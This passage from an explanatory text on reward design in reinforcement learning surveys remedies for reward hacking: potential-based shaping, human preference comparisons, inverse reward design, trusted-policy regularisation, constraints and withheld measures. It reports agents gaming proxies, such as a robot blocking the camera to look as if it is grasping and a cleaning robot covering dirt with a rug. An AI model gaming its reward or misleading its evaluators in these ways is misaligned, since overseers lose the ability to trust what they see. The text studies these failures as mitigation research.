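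$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term is zero if the final state has a potential of 0, and it shrinks to zero if the run never ends. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. This fails if a training run stops after a fixed number of steps in a state with a nonzero potential, because the first term then differs between policies.

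Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, the probe's original bonus, when set to 1, was harmless with a discount factor of 0.9 but harmful with 0.99.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as starting the action values at the potentials instead of at zero. The potential is therefore an initial guess that the agent can correct with experience, and it speeds up or slows down learning depending on how good it is.

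*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this form with the more common practice of rewarding the current state at every step. The docking satellite that hovered outside its corridor received this per-step reward for as long as it stayed close. With potentials, it would have received the reward for getting close only once.

Shaping of this kind takes almost no extra work, but it preserves every fault in the main objective. If ramming the station gives a higher return than approaching it gently, ramming will still give a higher return after shaping, and the probe may learn to ram it after less training.

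### Learning the reward from comparisons

Some outcomes, such as a good backflip, are easy to recognise but hard to score with a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a second network to supply the reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and picked the better one. The reward network learned to predict their choices, while the agent learned to raise the predicted reward.

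If the network gives the two clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the reward network gives two clips totals of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose the first is 73%. If people keep choosing the second clip, training lowers the first total and raises the second. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to about 71% and keeps a few careless answers from distorting the reward. They trained several reward networks and asked people mostly about pairs on which the networks disagreed, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

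They tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure the result. In eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. In seven Atari games, with about 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game *Enduro*, it beat the standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run.

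The method also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Feedback for the tasks with a hidden reward took between 30 minutes and five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

People have to keep giving feedback throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in *Pong* but not to score any, which produced very long rallies. The early clips came from an unskilled agent and contained nothing like these rallies, so the reward network had not been trained to rate them badly.

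The learned reward is still a proxy, because it measures what looks good to the people watching. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More comparisons from the same camera would have strengthened this behaviour, since the evaluators were honestly judging what they saw.

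People also cannot judge what a video does not show. The original robot tasks penalised large motor forces, and Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because an observer cannot see the forces. A spacecraft's fuel use would pose the same problem unless the display showed it.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the reward as one piece of evidence about what the designer wants, whereas ordinary training assumes that the reward is exactly what the designer wants. Rudner and Toner (2021) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that treating the objective as evidence makes the system more cautious in unfamiliar situations.

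The system starts with a set of possible true rewards $R$ and asks how likely the designer would have been to write the stated reward $\tilde{R}$ if each of them were correct:

$$P(R \mid \tilde{R}) \propto P(\tilde{R} \mid R)\,P(R)$$

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the training environment they have in mind. The stated reward is therefore strong evidence of what the designer wants in situations that occur in that environment, but weak evidence of what they want in other situations.

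Suppose the probe's designer never thought about dust clouds because there were none on the training routes. On a new route, a cloud lies between A and B. Under the stated reward, flying through it gives a return of 8.1, while a detour takes two more steps and gives 10 × 0.9⁴, or 6.56. A probe that maximises this reward flies through the cloud.

A probe that uses inverse reward design also takes into account a reward in which entering dust subtracts 20 from the return. Both rewards fit the designer's choice equally well, because dust made no difference in training. If the probe assigns each a probability of one half, flying through the cloud has an expected return of 8.1 − 10 = −1.9, and the detour is better. The probe would choose the detour even if it assigned harm a probability of only 8%.

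When the dust is harmless, this caution reduces the probe's return by 19%. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the system has to work out how it would have behaved under many different rewards. It doesn't protect against a danger that is missing from all the candidate rewards. For example, if the probe's sensors don't register dust, it cannot allow for the possibility that dust matters.

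The assumption that the reward worked well in training can also be wrong. The lagoon in *CoastRunners* was part of the course the agent trained on, so inverse reward design would count the agent's circling there as evidence that the designers wanted it to circle.

Rudner and Toner conclude that learning from feedback and inverse reward design do not guarantee a correct specification, and that the methods available in 2021 were often too costly or difficult to use.

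### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer may already have a policy that behaves acceptably, such as a clone of human drivers. The proxy is more trustworthy in situations that this reference policy often visits, because people have seen what happens there. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose definition of reward hacking starts from such a policy, measure the agreement between the proxy and the true reward by their correlation under it:

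$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{R_{\text{proxy}} - \bar{R}_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} \cdot \frac{R_{\text{true}} - \bar{R}_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\right]$$

The bars are averages and the $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations, all measured under the reference policy. So a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 can still be completely wrong in situations that never arise under that policy.

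Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), subtracts a penalty from the proxy return that grows as the new policy's visits differ from the reference policy's. The penalty is proportional to the square root of the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the share of time a policy spends on each action in each state. In a task with only two state-action pairs, if the new policy spends 50% of its time on one of them, the square root is 1.33 when the reference policy spends 10% of its time on that pair and 4.92 when it spends 1%. The new policy is therefore penalised more for exploiting situations that are rare under the reference policy.

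Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and prepare for the worst case. Their max-min method considers every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, finds the one under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy against it. They show that this is the same as maximising

$$r\,P - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

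where $P$ is the policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy. The result is a lower limit on how much the true reward improves, provided that the assumed correlation is right and the policy stays within situations the reference policy visits. With $r = 0.6$, $P = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1.25$, the true reward must improve by at least 0.2 standard deviations. If a second policy has the same proxy reward but a divergence of 2, its true reward could fall by 0.2.

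Liu and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks. In the motorway task, the proxy rewarded speed instead of short journeys. In the epidemic task, it left out political consequences. A simulated gardener was meant to water tomatoes but earned a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. A language model learned from a small network's ratings, with a much larger network's ratings as the true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was the cost of treatment and the true reward was the patient's health. Pan and colleagues had used health as the proxy and cost as the true reward, so researchers choose even the "true" reward in such tests.

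The table gives the true reward, which the policies never received in training. Higher is better, and each task has its own scale.

| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Epidemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Max-min improved on the reference policy in all five tasks. ORPO did better than max-min on three of them but made the epidemic outcome worse than under the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Other penalty strengths gave ORPO scores as high as −11.45 on the epidemic task, so tuning explains part of the poor result. According to Liu and colleagues, ORPO's penalty is normally tuned using the true reward, which a designer would not have in practice. They tuned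 their own method by its worst-case result.

A third version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed and acceleration, and searches for the worst weights. It scored −675 on the motorway and −9.90 in the epidemic, better than max-min in both. The designer can also use these weights to see which part of the proxy is most open to exploitation. But the method's worst-case results got worse when the test included quantities that were missing from training.

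Even with max-min's worst-case guarantee, a policy can do worse than the reference policy under some true reward that fits the assumptions. Liu and colleagues rescale the rewards so that the reference policy scores 0, and max-min's worst-case scores were all negative: −268 on the motorway, −63 in the epidemic, −1.7 for insulin and −1.4 for tomatoes. ORPO's worst-case scores were usually far lower.

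The result also depends heavily on the assumed correlation $r$. In the tomato task, max-min scored 8.24 with $r = 0.4$ but 0.16 with $r = 0.7$, much worse than the reference policy's 5.96. On the motorway, seven of the nine values tried gave a lower true reward than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose $r$ without some examples of the true reward.

Keeping a system close to a trusted policy also rules out some good but unexpected solutions. A Go program required to play much as humans do would have had little chance of finding Move 37.

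### Putting a limit on known exploits

Constrained learning gives the system a second number, a cost, and asks for the highest return whose cost stays below a limit $K$:

$$\max_\pi J_{\text{reward}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{cost}}(\pi) \leq K$$

A common way to enforce a limit on cost is to subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, and to raise $\lambda$ for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. If $\lambda$ is fixed, the policy may still exceed the limit when the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. A predictive controller, like the one that guarded the inspection spacecraft, can instead rule out forbidden actions as long as its model is accurate.

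Dharna and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might hide things under tables. Osei (2026) built a small version of this problem in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the squares with no visible dirt, from 20 at the start to a maximum of 24. The true reward is the number of units that reach the bin.

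Osei trained one deep Q-network on the sensor reading alone, and a second with a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or ending the run with dirt still on board. Both also received potential-based shaping rewards.

| Result after training | Sensor only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Units in the bin | 0 | 2 |
| Squares covered | 2 | 0 |

The penalty works because covering a square raises the sensor reading by 1 but costs 2. Osei also proves that in this grid the total rise in the sensor reading equals the number of units delivered plus the total cost. If a designer could keep the total cost of a run to at most $K$, the number of units delivered would be at least the rise in the reading minus $K$. The experiment used only the fixed penalty, so it did not test this guarantee.

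Osei writes that the second robot no longer abandoned dirt, but the paper's figures give it a cost of 1 with no covered squares, which means it finished the run still carrying a unit of dirt. Discounting may have contributed. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away counts for only 0.98, less than the immediate gain of 1 for picking up the dirt. The robot could therefore still gain by picking up dirt and abandoning it, although delivering it would have been better.

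It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The second network trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The paper doesn't describe any demonstrations for the first network. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the first network. A fair test would have used the same demonstrations and training time for both networks.

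Osei emphasises that the robot never receives the true reward, but the equation above can be used to calculate exactly how much dirt reached the bin from the sensor reading and the cost. The designer had to know both exploits and be able to detect them, and so could have subtracted them from the score. Constraints are more useful when the designer can recognise some unacceptable actions but cannot measure success as a whole. Even then they can be too strict, as with the docking satellite that avoided violations by staying outside its corridor.

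### Keeping one measure out of training

The sensor gave the same reading for both of Osei's robots, and only the count of units in the bin showed the difference between them. Designers can keep a measure like this count out of training and use it to check the result. It does not have to be quick enough to calculate after every training step, so it can be a slow laboratory test, an expert inspection or a trial on real hardware.

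A measure withheld from training helps only if its faults differ from those of the training reward. A second person watching the grasping robot through the same camera would also have been fooled, while a scale under the object would have shown that the robot never lifted it. The hidden tests that Zhao and colleagues used for programming agents revealed failures because they combined features that the visible tests checked separately.

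The check can reveal a gap, but the designers still have to close it. If they add the withheld measure to the reward, it is no longer an independent check and they need a new one. The measure also becomes less reliable as they use it to choose between policies. If nine policies are equally good and their scores on the measure differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. A final test therefore needs data that nobody used to choose the policy, which increases the total amount of data required.

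### Matching the remedy to the gap

The six remedies address different gaps, so a designer first has to find out which one is causing the trouble.

| Remedy | Gap it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | A training bonus that conflicts with the main objective | Choosing a potential |
| Human comparisons | An outcome that people recognise but cannot write down | Hours of feedback for each task |
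| Inverse reward design | New situations that the designer did not consider | Heavy computation and unnecessary detours |
| Staying near a trusted policy | A proxy that fails outside familiar behaviour | A good reference policy and some lost performance |
| Constraints | Exploits that the designer can name and detect | A way to detect each exploit |
| Withheld measures | Any difference that the second measure can show | Repeated independent tests |

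Shaping leaves the main objective unchanged, so it is the only one of the six methods with a guarantee that does not depend on guessing what the designer wants. The other methods that change training need extra information about the intention, whether from human judgements, a list of possible rewards, a trusted policy or known exploits, and their results can only be as good as that information.

Some failures need a different fix. The agent that ran past the coin had a correct reward, so its training has to include levels where the coin is not at the end of the course. Training against regret is meant to find such levels. The robots that slid along walls needed a corrected simulator. A measure withheld from training can reveal both problems, but only if somebody moves the coin or tests the robot in a real room.
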